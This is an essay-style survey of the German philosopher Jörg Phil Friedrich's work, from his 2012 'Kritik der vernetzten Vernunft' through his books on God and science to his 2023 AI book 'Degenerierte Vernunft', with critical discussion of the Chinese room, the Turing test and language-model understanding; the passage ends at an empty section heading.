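# Jörg Phil Friedrich: his path from physics and software to the philosophy of technology and AI

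## Physics, software work and the first book on life with the internet (to 2012)

Jörg Phil Friedrich is a German philosopher and IT entrepreneur in Münster who writes for a general readership. His later work includes books on belief in God and on artificial intelligence, as well as newspaper essays such as *Viel Neuland für Jürgen Habermas* (2022) in the weekly *der Freitag*.

Two other public figures are named Jörg Friedrich. One is a historian who wrote *Der Brand* (2002), a widely read and much-disputed account of the Allied bombing of German cities, and the other is an architect whose main office is in Hamburg. The philosopher is easiest to confuse with them in his early work, because he published his 2012 book as "Jörg Friedrich" and signed a lecture the same way a year later. His name still varied in a 2018 issue of the Zeitschrift für Kulturphilosophie, a German journal for the philosophy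 of culture, where he is "Jörg Phil Friedrich" on the contents page and "Jörg Friedrich" in the editorial. The author note in that issue lists the 2012 book as his, which confirms that both names belong to the same man.

The same note describes him as "Philosoph und IT-Unternehmer" and adds that he writes for online and print media on philosophical aspects of the present and of the networked world. The bookseller's note to his *Der plausible Gott* (2019) uses almost the same wording and adds Münster. Neither note mentions physics, a university, a degree or the name of a company, and neither shows when he trained, when he started in software or what his business makes. They do place him somewhat outside the academic profession, since he is listed as an IT entrepreneur while several other contributors to the journal issue are listed with a chair or a university post.

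### The book of 2012

Heise, a technology publisher in Hannover, published Friedrich's *Kritik der vernetzten Vernunft* ("Critique of Networked Reason") in 2012, in the book series of its online magazine Telepolis. The subtitle, *Philosophie für Netzbewohner*, means "Philosophy for Net Dwellers". The title echoes Immanuel Kant's *Kritik der reinen Vernunft* (*Critique of Pure Reason*, 1781). *Vernunft*, or reason, is the capacity to think and judge on grounds, and a *Kritik* in Kant's sense examines what that capacity can and cannot do, rather than finding fault with it. Friedrich's introduction has a section on what the word *Kritik* means.

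The book's structure is also Kantian, with four parts that follow Kant's four questions in order. Kant summed up the interests of reason in three questions in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He added the fourth in his lectures on logic, published in 1800, and remarked that the other three all lead back to it.

| Kant's question | Title of Friedrich's part | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| What can I know? (*Was kann ich wissen?*) | What does anyone know, anyway? (*Was weiß man schon?*) | 7–60 |
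| What ought I to do? (*Was soll ich tun?*) | What to do? (*Was tun?*) | 61–132 |
| What may I hope? (*Was darf ich hoffen?*) | Is there hope? (*Gibt es Hoffnung?*) | 133–154 |
| What is the human being? (*Was ist der Mensch?*) | What is the human being? (*Was ist der Mensch?*) | 155–162 |

Kant's first three questions are in the first person and use modal verbs, asking what I *can* know, what I *ought* to do and what I *may* hope. Friedrich drops both features, which makes his versions sound more like everyday speech. *Was tun?* is also the German title of Lenin's pamphlet on revolutionary organisation, and the part of Friedrich's book with that title does discuss revolutions. Kant thought all the other questions came back to what the human being is, but Friedrich gives that question eight pages and action seventy-two.

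In the first part, Friedrich begins his discussion of knowledge with everyday forecasts and news. Sections on whether one can "know" anything about the future and on knowing what is happening right now are followed by ones headed "Why do I believe the app?", "It depends on how important the knowledge is for me" and, as a thesis, "Knowing means: trusting technology". He then turns to the traditional philosophical question of whether one can doubt everything. In the second part, he again uses a heading to state a thesis, that online communication lacks *Leiblichkeit*, roughly "bodily presence", from *Leib*, the body as a person lives in it. This section is one of several on political organisation, and it comes between one on the weaknesses of the coming revolutions and one on overestimating oneself in a closed net.

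### What he meant by networked reason

The following year, Friedrich explained the idea behind the title, and the point about the body, to a lay audience in Hamburg at the Kirchentag, the large congress of German Protestants. The text of his talk, *Vernetzt-Sein als Lebensbedingung?* ("Is being networked a condition of life?"; Friedrich, 2013), opens with the addresses of the book's website and Facebook page. He answers no to the talk's question. People have always had ties to one another, but networking is in his view one particular kind of tie, neither inborn nor a product of the internet.

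Friedrich points out that sociologists were using the term "social network" in the 1980s, well before online friends lists existed. They used it to describe family relations that people no longer entered for good and that they chose, within limits, to suit their situation at the time. He compares such a tie to the knot that holds a boat to a jetty. The knot holds the boat in wind and waves, but comes undone with one pull when the owner wants to move on.

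Friedrich then criticizes what he takes to be the standard story about the internet, in which technology advances by itself and people adapt, with at best some influence over its direction. He calls this picture materialist and blames a century and a half of Marxism for it. In Marx's scheme, the economic base shapes the cultural superstructure, and replacing factories with data centres produces the familiar claim that the internet is changing how we think. Friedrich grants that the tools within reach affect how people find things out. Someone who wants to know what the word *Attitüde* means will use a dictionary if the computer is off, and a search engine if the phone is closer than the book. But he thinks the available tools don't explain why search engines exist in the first place.

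In Friedrich's own explanation, people first wanted to obtain information and coordinate their actions in a networked way, and this wish led to social networks and eventually to technical ones. He calls the method of thinking and acting behind this wish "networked reason" and holds that it shaped even details such as followers and "Like" buttons. On this view, a critique of the internet has to be mainly a critique of the needs it serves. He finds this encouraging because people who drive a development, even unknowingly, are not helpless against it.

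His main evidence is the failure of the virtual world Second Life. Around 2008 it received enormous publicity, and commentators worried about its effect on the minds of a generation. Five years later hardly anyone talked about it. Friedrich concludes that a new service survives only if it connects with a stable, existing need, and that users otherwise get bored and leave. When critics say that the big networks work against their users' interests, he replies that users themselves may not care about the interests the critics have in mind.

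This is a useful corrective, but the evidence supports only part of it. Second Life shows that publicity cannot create lasting demand at will, but not that demand for the successful services existed beforehand. If survival is the only sign of an established need, the claim cannot be proved wrong. Users are also less free to move on than he suggests, because leaving a network means leaving behind the contacts who stay. His own observation that online exchange increasingly becomes its own purpose, whereas people in networks outside the internet exchange information for some further purpose, also counts against the thesis. Instead of arranging to cook together, he says, people online send each other recipes and photographs of the food. If that is right, the technical network did more than serve a wish that people already had.

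Friedrich's positive account of what a network is holds up better, and it doesn't depend on computers. He gives networks four features. A network has a *topic*, which limits what its participants talk about. They exchange *information*, in the sense of bare facts. Each participant has a *role*, so scientists network as scientists, not as stamp collectors or parents of teenagers. Participation is a *membership*, which people choose fairly freely and can end. He quotes Rilke's poem on parting, in which something beautifully joined is held up once more and torn, and contrasts this with quitting a network, where nothing tears and someone merely pulls out a plug.

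Friedrich thinks people want ties like these because they want autonomy. In his summary of Kant's moral philosophy, autonomous people do not follow anyone else in their actions without considering what they themselves will. They still cannot manage alone, so they compromise by forming networks, in which they freely join with others for definite purposes and make other connections when those purposes change. He dates the wish for such arrangements to the rise of modern functional thinking, which relies on the logic of the natural sciences, and conjectures that the first modern scientists and philosophers may also have been the first networkers.

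Unlike a network, a family is something people belong to without having chosen it, and as whole persons. Friedrich says he belongs to his family as the human being he is, not in his role as father, and that this is why he is, among other things, somebody's father. In his view, people can think of fatherhood as a role only if they already have the idea of a network and apply it to the family. He also has some sympathy with those who had recently mocked the word *Netzgemeinde* as a name for Germany's online activists. *Gemeinde* means a parish or congregation, whose members give up some autonomy for the sake of what they have in common.

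Friedrich argues that a pure network is impossible as long as people have to meet in person, because it is hard to reduce someone who is physically present to a single role. Offline networks try to do this with uniforms, strict rules of conduct and fixed forms of speech, but they never fully succeed. He borrows an image from Hannah Arendt's *Vita activa*, in which acting means weaving a thread into an existing fabric. People who get in each other's way change each other's paths and cannot be cleanly separated afterwards. On the internet, anonymity and writing reduce people to a single role far more thoroughly than uniforms do. He finds it striking that people still mostly exchange text, although sound and video have long been available, and that Twitter, with its limit at the time of 140 characters, is such a success. Text is efficient and lets everyone answer in their own time. But when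 someone drops out of a written discussion, the others never learn whether that person agrees, has lost interest, or is angry, ill or dead.

Friedrich's observation about text has aged, because video calls and short films are now an ordinary part of online life, and a face on a screen is harder to reduce to a role than a line of type. Anonymity was never universal either, since many people used Facebook under their own names in 2013. His description is best read as a limiting case that real services approach to different degrees. He seems to allow for this when he says that a network that relies on physical meetings always has some weaving in it.

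Friedrich argues that a mere network lacks the power to bind people. The lecture opens with the fishermen among Jesus's disciples, who were tending their nets when he called them. A fishing net consists of long threads looped around one another, and it exists to hold something else. If one thread breaks, the whole net is weakened until someone mends it, whereas a computer network is designed not to depend on any single connection. Friedrich applies this contrast to people. In his account, a community holds values and creates obligations, while a network preserves only the autonomy of those who take part, so it can build neither trust nor obligation and gives the individual no security. This becomes a problem when someone mistakes a network for a community, especially if that person has no other ties.

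Friedrich's claim that a network cannot build trust is the one that most needs support, and he derives it from his definition without looking at cases. The obvious test would be people who met online and came to rely on each other before they met in person. He could answer that such people have stopped being mere members and have begun to weave. That would save the claim but make it nearly true by definition.

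Friedrich advises bringing more flesh and blood into the network, which leads him to a conclusion he expects to surprise parents. He thinks children who post pictures and films of their parties and private lives reduce anonymity and restore some of the bodily presence missing online, though adults usually present such posting as a danger. He reassures parents that fewer people look at these pictures than one thinks and that new material soon buries them. He compares them to rubbish on a tip, which could still reveal its owner's tastes if anyone dug down to it. The comparison suits casual viewers, but is less reassuring about someone looking for a particular child, who can use a search engine to find the buried pictures.

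He doesn't recommend leaving the internet. Letters and the telephone also ran over networks, and people used them to keep up relationships that had begun elsewhere. The internet can do the same for friends who have moved away or with whom people would otherwise lose touch, and it can help maintain existing trust over a distance.

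## Essays and books on digital life, God and public debate (2013 to 2022)

According to the author note in his 2019 book on God, Friedrich was born in 1965, studied physics and meteorology, and earned a diploma in meteorology in 1989. He took up philosophy at the start of the 2000s and completed a master's degree. Since then he has written essays and articles on practical philosophy, which deals with how people should act and live together.

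He wrote for quite different readers. His 2018 essay on the digital world appeared in the academic *Zeitschrift für Kulturphilosophie*, and his 2022 review of Jürgen Habermas appeared in *der Freitag*. Between those two pieces, the philosophy publisher Karl Alber published two of his books in a single year.

### A digital world before computers

The 2018 essay opens a group of articles on digitalisation that came out of conferences at two German universities. Matthias Kettner, who commissioned the articles, complained in his editorial that most people still thought of digitalisation as mainly a technical revolution. He preferred to speak of digital cultural change. Friedrich goes further and argues that the cultural change came first.

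Friedrich (2018) begins *Die Herkunft der digitalen Welt* ("The Origin of the Digital World") with the meaning of the word "digitalisation". Taken literally, it means making a copy of something that people can see or hear again only with a device. A film camera and a projector would already meet that definition. Radio and television also sent copies instantly to any number of places, but broadcasters knew little about their audience, or even whether they had one. In digital media, information about how people use a copy goes straight back to the sender, who designs the next product around it, and on the platforms anyone can be the first to send. People therefore keep switching between sender and recipient, and Friedrich argues that this switching makes digitalisation revolutionary.

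He then asks what kind of society would want such a technology, and bases his answer on a distinction between information and stories. Information consists of values for attributes that a community has agreed on in advance, such as a person's age, height, eye colour and schooling. It is precise and measurable, and Friedrich calls it digital, whereas stories are analogue. On this view, people became digital when they began to think that such measurements captured what mattered about someone, not when they later typed their height into a dating site.

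His main example is a forester teaching an apprentice which trees to fell. The forester might say that the small, weak ones should go unless they have it in them to grow tall, and then point to cases. The apprentice asks about particular trees rather than for a formula, and gradually gets a feel for the answer. Alternatively, the forester could lay down a rule to fell every tree under two metres whose trunk measures no more than ten centimetres, unless it stands more than five metres from its nearest neighbour. The rule reduces each tree to three values. This reduction takes two steps, first sorting things into classes (trees, shrubs, mushrooms) and then recording the attributes that belong to each class. Edibility, for instance, is an attribute of mushrooms but not of trees. To someone who experienced the forest in a wholly analogue way, a mushroom might be mighty, a tree slender, and a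 particular tree the one they had climbed as a child.

Friedrich argues that acting on the digital picture works so well, despite how much it leaves out, because people who think this way also rebuild reality until it fits. They standardise and measure a part of the world, and within that part the picture is then accurate. He doesn't regard this as a loss, because untamed reality is unpredictable and therefore dangerous, and people gain freedom when they can plan. This is also why they want to extend the measured area, and why they welcomed first computers, then networks and then mobile devices, each of which supplied information faster or in more places. He dates the start of digitalisation to standard road widths, traffic rules, official forms and the tabular CV, and he thinks bureaucracy did more for it than the invention of the computer.

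In a footnote, Friedrich contrasts this with the view of Martin Heidegger, who described a similar "one-track thinking" in lectures of 1951 and 1952 and saw it as a consequence of the rule of technology. Friedrich reverses cause and effect, much as he reversed the usual story about the internet in his 2013 Hamburg lecture.

The essay's version of the argument is better supported than the lecture's. In the lecture, the only sign that people had really wanted a networked service was that it survived. Official forms and tabular CVs are older than the internet, so they are independent evidence of the habit Friedrich describes. But they don't show whose wish the habit served. An applicant fills in a form because an office requires it, and the predictability may mostly benefit the office. He ends the essay by arguing that digitalisation is and will remain a joy because understandable human interests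 and longings drive it. That doesn't follow if the interests driving it belong to different people from those who live with the results.

The two halves of the essay also fit together less well than he suggests. In the first half, digitalisation differs from broadcasting because recipients can reply, but in the second it begins with things like road widths, to which nobody can reply. A hunger for reliable information explains the computer and the mobile phone fairly well, but not why so many recipients wanted to become senders. Near the end, Friedrich remarks that people on social media tell stories rather than exchange information. This may well be the missing explanation, but it conflicts with his earlier statement that the messages people create and send in digital media are information.

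He does see a drawback, since hikers who find their way by smartphone are helpless once the battery is empty or the signal fails. A sensible hiker therefore carries a map and compass and has learned to use them. But someone who wants to learn this today will probably look for a YouTube video in which a distant expert explains it. Friedrich takes such uses, along with the enthusiasm for geocaching and Pokémon Go, as signs that human reason will never become purely digital. He thinks reason always involves more than measuring and calculating, and is also "intuitiv-sorgenvoll-tastend" (intuitive, worried and groping its way). He admits that he cannot argue for this fully in the space he has.

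### A case for God by someone who doesn't believe

*Der plausible Gott* ("The Plausible God") came out in May 2019. In the personal preface that opens it, Friedrich says he grew up in an atheist world and long thought belief in God slightly ridiculous. When he studied philosophy, theological questions at first attracted him as exercises, such as how a God could know everything and people still be free. He says he still doesn't believe. He finds his own arguments plausible, but they don't change the atheism he formed in his youth, and he concludes that people aren't necessarily convinced by what is plausible. He wrote the book mainly to promote tolerance, and wants to show unbelievers that their position is no more plausible than that of believers.

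Friedrich defines "plausible" by imagining a group of competent speakers, one of whom states a conviction and gives reasons for it. If nobody who understands the reasons can raise a sensible objection, the conviction counts as knowledge in that group. If the speaker refuses to give reasons, or gives ones that the others find absurd, it is mere opinion. A plausible conviction lies between knowledge and opinion. The others can follow the reasons but don't find them compelling, and someone may argue for the opposite with reasons that are no more compelling. Friedrich considers belief in God plausible in this sense because he thinks nobody can prove or disprove that God exists.

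Before arguing for God, he spends a chapter on what "exist" means. He considers physical things, organisations and institutions, the objects of science, and fictions, and rejects the idea that only things located in space and time exist. He argues instead that if someone's lasting success in acting makes sense only if they have good grounds for believing in a thing, it is reasonable to agree that the thing exists.

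The case has two parts, each starting from something that Friedrich thinks a purely materialist view cannot explain. The first is the human subject, who can say "I", find things beautiful and want to protect them, and tell good from evil by conscience. Friedrich holds that one cannot reduce such a being to matter, and he looks for an infinite mind that could have caused it. The second is the existence of natural laws. Science explains events by laws, but this doesn't explain why there are any laws, why they hold at several levels of explanation, or why human beings can understand them. A creator who made rational creatures, with a reason similar to his own but limited, would account for all of this. Friedrich develops his idea of God from the problems it is supposed to solve, rather than defining God at the outset.

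Friedrich concedes that these problems might have another solution, though he sees no consistent attempt at one. This is the weakest point of his argument. Even if materialism fails to explain the mind, a person can reject it without accepting a creator, for instance by treating mind as a basic feature of nature. And if the existence of finite minds is puzzling, the existence of an infinite one is hardly less so, and a defender of the argument would have to say why the creator needs no further explanation.

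The definition of plausibility also supports less than Friedrich wants it to. It sorts convictions into three classes but doesn't rank them within a class. Belief and unbelief may both be plausible in his sense even if one has much better reasons, so he cannot infer from the definition alone that unbelief is "no more plausible". The classification also depends on who belongs to the group, since theologians and neuroscientists may disagree about which reasons are absurd. The case for tolerance still holds, because it requires only that believers have reasons an unbeliever can follow. Friedrich is a fairly good example of an unbeliever who follows them.

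Friedrich's answer to the problem of suffering comes from the same picture of creation. As he sees it, a God who makes free and creative beings with limited reason cannot spare them all suffering, but can give them the ability to overcome it and to improve their own future and that of their surroundings. This answer works best for the harm people cause through their own choices and mistakes. It is harder to apply to an earthquake, or to an illness that kills a child too young to learn or decide anything, and it doesn't cover the suffering of animals before there were any people. It also limits God's power. Friedrich addresses the question of limits in the last chapter, which has a separate section on God's omnipotence and goodness.

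Friedrich (2024) later returned to the subject in a theological journal. In *Der plausible Gott und die Hoffnung in der Krise* ("The Plausible God and Hope in the Crisis"), he asks why God would create a being that endangers the rest of creation. He argues that the hope and resilience people show in a crisis reveal a creator God's plausibility rather than cast doubt on it. He also thinks that when their inherited image of God clashes with experience, many people give up the belief too quickly instead of examining the image. His inquiry sets aside the stories of the holy books and isn't about the Christian God in particular, although he grants that it remains tied to the Western idea of God it starts from.

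### What makes science scientific

Friedrich's other book of 2019, *Ist Wissenschaft, was Wissen schafft?*, examines the authority of the sciences in which he had trained. The title puns on *Wissenschaft* (science) and *Wissen schafft* ("creates knowledge"). Friedrich (2019) observes that people accept scientific justifications even when they don't understand them, and trust no other human practice as much. Yet philosophers have argued for almost a century about what makes a practice scientific without agreeing on an answer.

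He finds this surprising because most people can easily sort the disciplines. Physics and literary studies count as sciences in the broad German sense of *Wissenschaft*, while acting and journalism don't. The usual criteria fail to explain the difference. One proposal he discusses requires results that others can check, an open outcome, and the disclosure of sources and premises. But a criminal court and a reporter reconstructing an event should also meet those standards, and nobody calls their work science.

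Friedrich arranges the existing theories along a spectrum. Philosophers such as Karl Popper, at one end, start from the finished theory and tend to imagine an ideal researcher who could in principle work alone. This approach may miss real science, especially in disciplines far from the ideal. Sociologists and historians such as Bruno Latour and Steven Shapin, at the other end, start from what people in laboratories actually do and find ambitions, institutions and outside pressures. Their approach may describe so many social conditions that it leaves no way to tell a science from a religion or a business. Friedrich places work on experiments, in which researchers change or simplify their object to study it, between the two. He wants to combine these approaches, and the heading of the chapter after his survey describes being scientific as the "sedimentation" of a consensus about findings, presumably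 meaning that agreed results settle into a layer on which later work can build.

He separates this question from whether scientific results give people *Wissen*, knowledge in the sense of insight into what is happening in the world. A finding can improve technology without giving most people that insight. The last chapter asks whether philosophy itself is a science that creates knowledge.

### The review of Habermas

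In his review in *der Freitag*, Friedrich applies these habits of argument to a theory by Jürgen Habermas. Habermas had made his name in 1962 with *Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit* (*The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*), a study of the shared space of debate in which citizens form their political opinions. Sixty years later, in a short book on a new transformation of this space, he argued that the internet and social media had damaged it and put democracy at risk. One of his reasons was that digital platforms turn every user into a potential author, without the editors who used to check what reached the public.

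The review's title, *Viel Neuland für Jürgen Habermas*, means roughly "Much uncharted territory for Jürgen Habermas" and recalls Angela Merkel's widely mocked remark of 2013 that the internet was *Neuland* for everyone. Friedrich nevertheless begins with a patient account of Habermas's method, which he advises readers not to skip. Habermas asks what people must take for granted to participate in politics at all, rather than describing politics as it is or prescribing how it should be. A woman who goes to vote must believe that her vote counts as it should and that she will get roughly what her party promised. If experience keeps contradicting her, she will stop voting. Friedrich recognises the strength of this approach, because readers who hold these assumptions but don't see them confirmed by experience will notice at once that the political system is in danger.

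Friedrich then tests Habermas's requirement that there be a recognisable connection between what voters decide and what the government does. He argues that this holds only in normal times. No party could have put its response to a pandemic or a war into a programme it adopted a year earlier, and he doubts that the German Greens should have kept to their campaign slogan against sending weapons to war zones. A voter may therefore be rational not to expect her party to keep to its programme.

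This is a good point against a literal reading, but Habermas asked only for a recognisable connection, not for promises kept word for word. A party can break with its programme and still explain the break by values its voters share. Friedrich doesn't say what voters may expect instead once a crisis begins, or how long a government may use the crisis as a justification. This mattered in 2022, when a war followed a pandemic.

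His main objection is that Habermas describes a decline and overlooks how much has stayed the same. Talk in online groups continues the talk in the works canteen and at the regulars' table in the pub. Newspapers continue on their web portals, and their digital subscriptions are growing. Most of the information shared on social media comes from professional newsrooms, and Facebook and Twitter have begun to control what users post. Friedrich gives his own article as an example. People read it as closely online as in print, he says, and they share the link just as readers used to recommend articles to each other. To him, Habermas's analysis reads as if it were ten or even twenty years old. He is more troubled that Habermas could cite recent work by colleagues in support, which suggests to him that political science as a whole may not know the online world very well.

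Friedrich gives no figures for these claims, and some of them would prove little even if true. Growth in digital subscriptions doesn't show that they replace the income newspapers lost in print. Newsrooms may write most of what people share, but a platform's ranking software can still determine how many people see it. Facebook's and Twitter's rules were also a weak example of regulation, since a company can change its own rules, as Twitter did after Elon Musk bought it a few weeks later. Germany's 2017 law requiring large platforms to remove illegal posts would have been a better example.

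The comparison with the canteen is hard to reconcile with Friedrich's earlier work. In 2013 he argued that people online meet in a single role and can easily leave. Colleagues in a canteen haven't chosen each other for their opinions and will see each other again the next day, so they have some reason to put up with disagreement. In the 2018 essay he argued that the revolutionary part of digitalisation is the constant switching between sender and recipient, which is close to Habermas's worry that all users have become authors. He could still maintain that this change has done democracy little harm, but it is hard to see how he could deny that the structure has changed.

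Friedrich ends by suggesting that the causes of democracy's troubles may lie entirely outside the public sphere, though he doesn't name any. He adds that theorists who look for them only in virtual space may never find them.

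## "Degenerierte Vernunft" and his public comments on AI (2023 to 2026)

Friedrich set out his view of artificial intelligence in *Degenerierte Vernunft* ("Degenerate Reason"), published by Claudius in Munich in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 125-page essay is for readers without philosophical training, and its subtitle translates as "Artificial Intelligence and the Nature of Thought". Friedrich holds that programs like ChatGPT communicate without meaning anything, and that people mistake this for reason because their idea of reason has become too narrow. He hopes the machines will prompt a *Neubesinnung*, a fresh reflection, on what human intelligence consists of.

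In *Jörg Phil Friedrich*, a review for the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft*, Jürgen Riethmüller (2024) credits Friedrich with asking the real questions at a time when a surprising amount of what people said about such programs was pure speculation. Riethmüller finds the claim about communication without meaning convincing but is much less satisfied with how Friedrich arrives at his idea of reason.

### Masterpieces as a wrong turning

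In his opening pages, Friedrich concludes that if a machine can produce something comparable to the works people regarded as the height of human achievement, those works may never have shown what makes us human. This contradicts a common argument that creativity sets humans apart from AI. He suggests that people prized certain products because they seemed especially creative or masterly, and that the methods and aims behind them then became ends in themselves. What looked so special may have been "eine Spielerei, eine Ablenkung" (a trifle, a distraction) that hid what matters about human beings. Riethmüller calls this a strong thesis on which opinions may differ, and contrasts it with the praise of art by Friedrich Schiller, who wrote in 1795 that people are fully human only when they play.

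The thesis is plausible for chess, which many people once took as a test of intelligence but which looked more like a specialised skill after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It is less plausible for love letters. A program may write one as good as any person's, but this hardly shows that writing love letters was a distraction, because much of their point is who writes them and to whom. If a machine can match a human product, that shows only that the product alone doesn't reveal what kind of being made it. Friedrich could have settled for this weaker conclusion, which is all he needs for his later argument that good answers don't prove understanding.

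How the machine came to match the works also matters. The philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter argued in the newspaper *Die Welt* that AI can write like Shakespeare but only copies. According to *WELT guest article*, a summary by bidt, the Bavarian digital research institute on whose board Nida-Rümelin sits, they called chatbots large and highly effective plagiarism machines that give no sources. If they are right, a convincing imitation of Shakespeare counts in favour of Shakespeare, because without him there would be nothing to imitate. Friedrich agrees with them that chatbots produce language without meaning, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the works.

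Friedrich's view of human beings faces a further difficulty, which grows with every advance in AI. If each thing a machine masters turns out never to have been essential to us, no machine could ever count against it, and less and less remains that is essential. Schubert describes a related pattern in *Kritische Theorie und KI*, drawing on Walter Benjamin's essay on art in the age of mechanical reproduction. Benjamin thought that reproduction stripped artworks of their aura. Schubert asks whether AI might do the same to human intelligence, and observes that quite a few scientists have worked hard to protect the supposed aura of human thought. Friedrich readily gives up the aura of the masterpiece, but he keeps one for reason, whose "wild beauty" he praises towards the end of his essay.

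### What "we" mean by intelligence

Friedrich begins his main argument with the word "artificial" and questions its usual contrast with "natural". The word is ambiguous, since artificial light is real light that people have made, whereas an artificial flower isn't a flower. Much of the dispute over chatbots is about whether artificial intelligence is more like the light or the flower, and Friedrich eventually concludes that it is closer to the flower.

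He then turns to "intelligence" and "reason", which he says people in the general debate mostly use as synonyms. He proposes that intelligence would be "die Praxis des Verstehens", the practice of understanding, and adds that it apparently goes beyond reason. Computer scientists tend to define intelligence without mentioning understanding. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an overview from the University of Würzburg, Frank Puppe quotes a definition that covers any device that perceives its environment and acts to maximise its chance of achieving its goals. A self-driving car could meet this definition whether or not it understands traffic.

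Riethmüller objects that Friedrich's only authority for his concepts is what "we" understand by them, which in practice means everyday usage as Friedrich sees it. This is a reasonable place to start, since anyone who asks whether a machine is intelligent has to know what the word means, and usage is good evidence of that. But usage cannot support Friedrich's sharp distinction between intelligence and reason. If people mostly use the two words as synonyms, he is proposing to change ordinary usage and has to defend the change on other grounds. Riethmüller asks how, and by what, intelligence goes beyond reason.

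Usage also changes. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was early by a couple of decades, but a philosopher who relies on what "we" say could find that usage has changed even though the machines still work the same way.

Riethmüller also complains that René Descartes and Immanuel Kant are missing from the book. This is forgivable in a short book for a general readership, but both would have been useful to Friedrich. Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever someone said to it. For centuries, flexible conversation therefore looked like good evidence of a mind, and anyone who now denies that it is should explain why. Kant pointed out that rules cannot tell people how to apply them without further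 rules, which would raise the same problem again. He concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but not learn from instruction. This is close to Friedrich's 2018 example of the forester's apprentice, who learns which trees to fell by looking at cases.

The apprentice example fits Friedrich's argument less well given how the new systems learn. A large language model splits text into short pieces and calculates how likely each possible piece is to come next. Its predictions are useless at first, but training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the predictions fit an enormous amount of existing text. Developers then usually reward the kinds of answer they want. Nobody writes down a rule for what to say. The model improves by going through cases, as the apprentice does, so Friedrich can't dismiss it with his 2018 contrast between a feel for the matter and a formula.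 He could still say that the model has only text, unlike the apprentice, who stands among trees.

### From Turing's test to Searle's room

Turing wanted a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. If the questioner can't tell, the machine has done as well as anyone could reasonably ask.

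When Friedrich wrote, people could still argue about whether chatbots could pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) report five-minute conversations in which questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona. The result doesn't weaken Friedrich's case, because he thinks a machine could pass without understanding a word.

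For this he relies on the American philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 distinguished "weak" AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Friedrich, like many others, now applies the terms to the systems themselves, so ChatGPT counts as weak AI and the thinking machines of films and novels as strong AI. A system could outperform every human being at every task and still be weak AI in this sense if it had no mind.

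Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in slips with Chinese characters on them. The person looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The answers read like those of a native speaker, yet the person does not understand the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer also only handles symbols by their shape.

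The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese. Whether his answer succeeds depends largely on how far we trust our intuitions about a feat no human could perform. A rulebook good enough for a real conversation would be unimaginably long, and working out a single answer by hand could take many lifetimes.

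Friedrich writes that after more than four decades we have to agree with Searle's intuition, but his own conclusion goes further. He says that how AI systems work has nothing to do with human intelligence and reveals nothing about what makes up human reason, because it comes about differently and follows other principles. Searle's thought experiment doesn't establish that. Birds and aeroplanes fly by different means, but the same laws of airflow help biologists and engineers understand both. If a program that only predicts text can hold a sensible conversation, people learn at least that sensible conversation requires less than they had supposed, and Friedrich himself reasons this way about masterpieces.

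Riethmüller also notes the absence of the current philosophical debate about AI, especially from the United States, and this omission matters more than that of Descartes. Researchers had already developed both a sharper version of Friedrich's claim about meaning and some evidence against it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can take the place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has no experience of bears or sticks.

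On the other side, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal values, although they had never shown it a board. When they changed those values, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. This is far from knowing what a game is or why anyone would want to win one, but it is hard to describe such a model as shuffling symbols that stand for nothing. A reader of *Degenerierte Vernunft* would want to know what Friedrich makes of this result.

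### The circus animal and the physics problem

Friedrich compares an AI system to a trained circus animal. The animal may give a "scheinbar richtige Antwort" (a seemingly right answer) to a question that people would normally expect only a rational being to answer, but it doesn't know what it is doing or what its answer means to the audience.

The comparison recalls Clever Hans, a horse that amazed Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly made a tiny movement when the taps reached the right number. Hans wasn't doing arithmetic, and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight.

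One can test AI the same way by asking it questions whose answers nobody has published. Suppose a physicist gives a model such a calculation, the model's answer differs from the physicist's, and the physicist then finds the mistake in the human solution. The model could not have picked up the answer from its examiner, as Hans did, because the examiner had it wrong.

Whether a case like this refutes Friedrich depends on what he meant by *scheinbar*. Careful German writers use the word for a deceptive appearance, although in everyday speech it often just means "apparently". If he meant that the answers only look right, the case would refute him. It would also count against the charge of plagiarism, at least in its simple form, since there would be no published solution to copy. If he meant that the machine doesn't know what its right answers mean, the case wouldn't refute him, because in Searle's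 room the answers are perfect from the start, and no number of correct answers could show that anyone inside understands them.

Friedrich can't accept this as easily as Searle can. Searle thought that brains produce understanding, and that a person either has it or lacks it regardless of performance. Friedrich calls intelligence a *practice* of understanding, and people can observe a practice. Teachers judge whether a physics student understands a calculation by whether the student can do a new one and spot a mistake in the textbook. Friedrich takes such ordinary standards as his guide, and a system that did both would meet at least part of this one.

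Friedrich could reply with the argument of his 2018 essay that reason is always more than calculation. In the imagined case, the physicist chose the problem and stated it precisely, so the model only had to calculate. It didn't have to consider which question was worth asking, and it had no stake in getting the answer right. This defence would be reasonable, but it gives up the comparison with a circus animal, which does no physics at all, not even badly or without caring about it. The book's title suggests a real but reduced kind of reason, and would describe such a system better than the comparison does.

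### Degenerate reason and its forerunners

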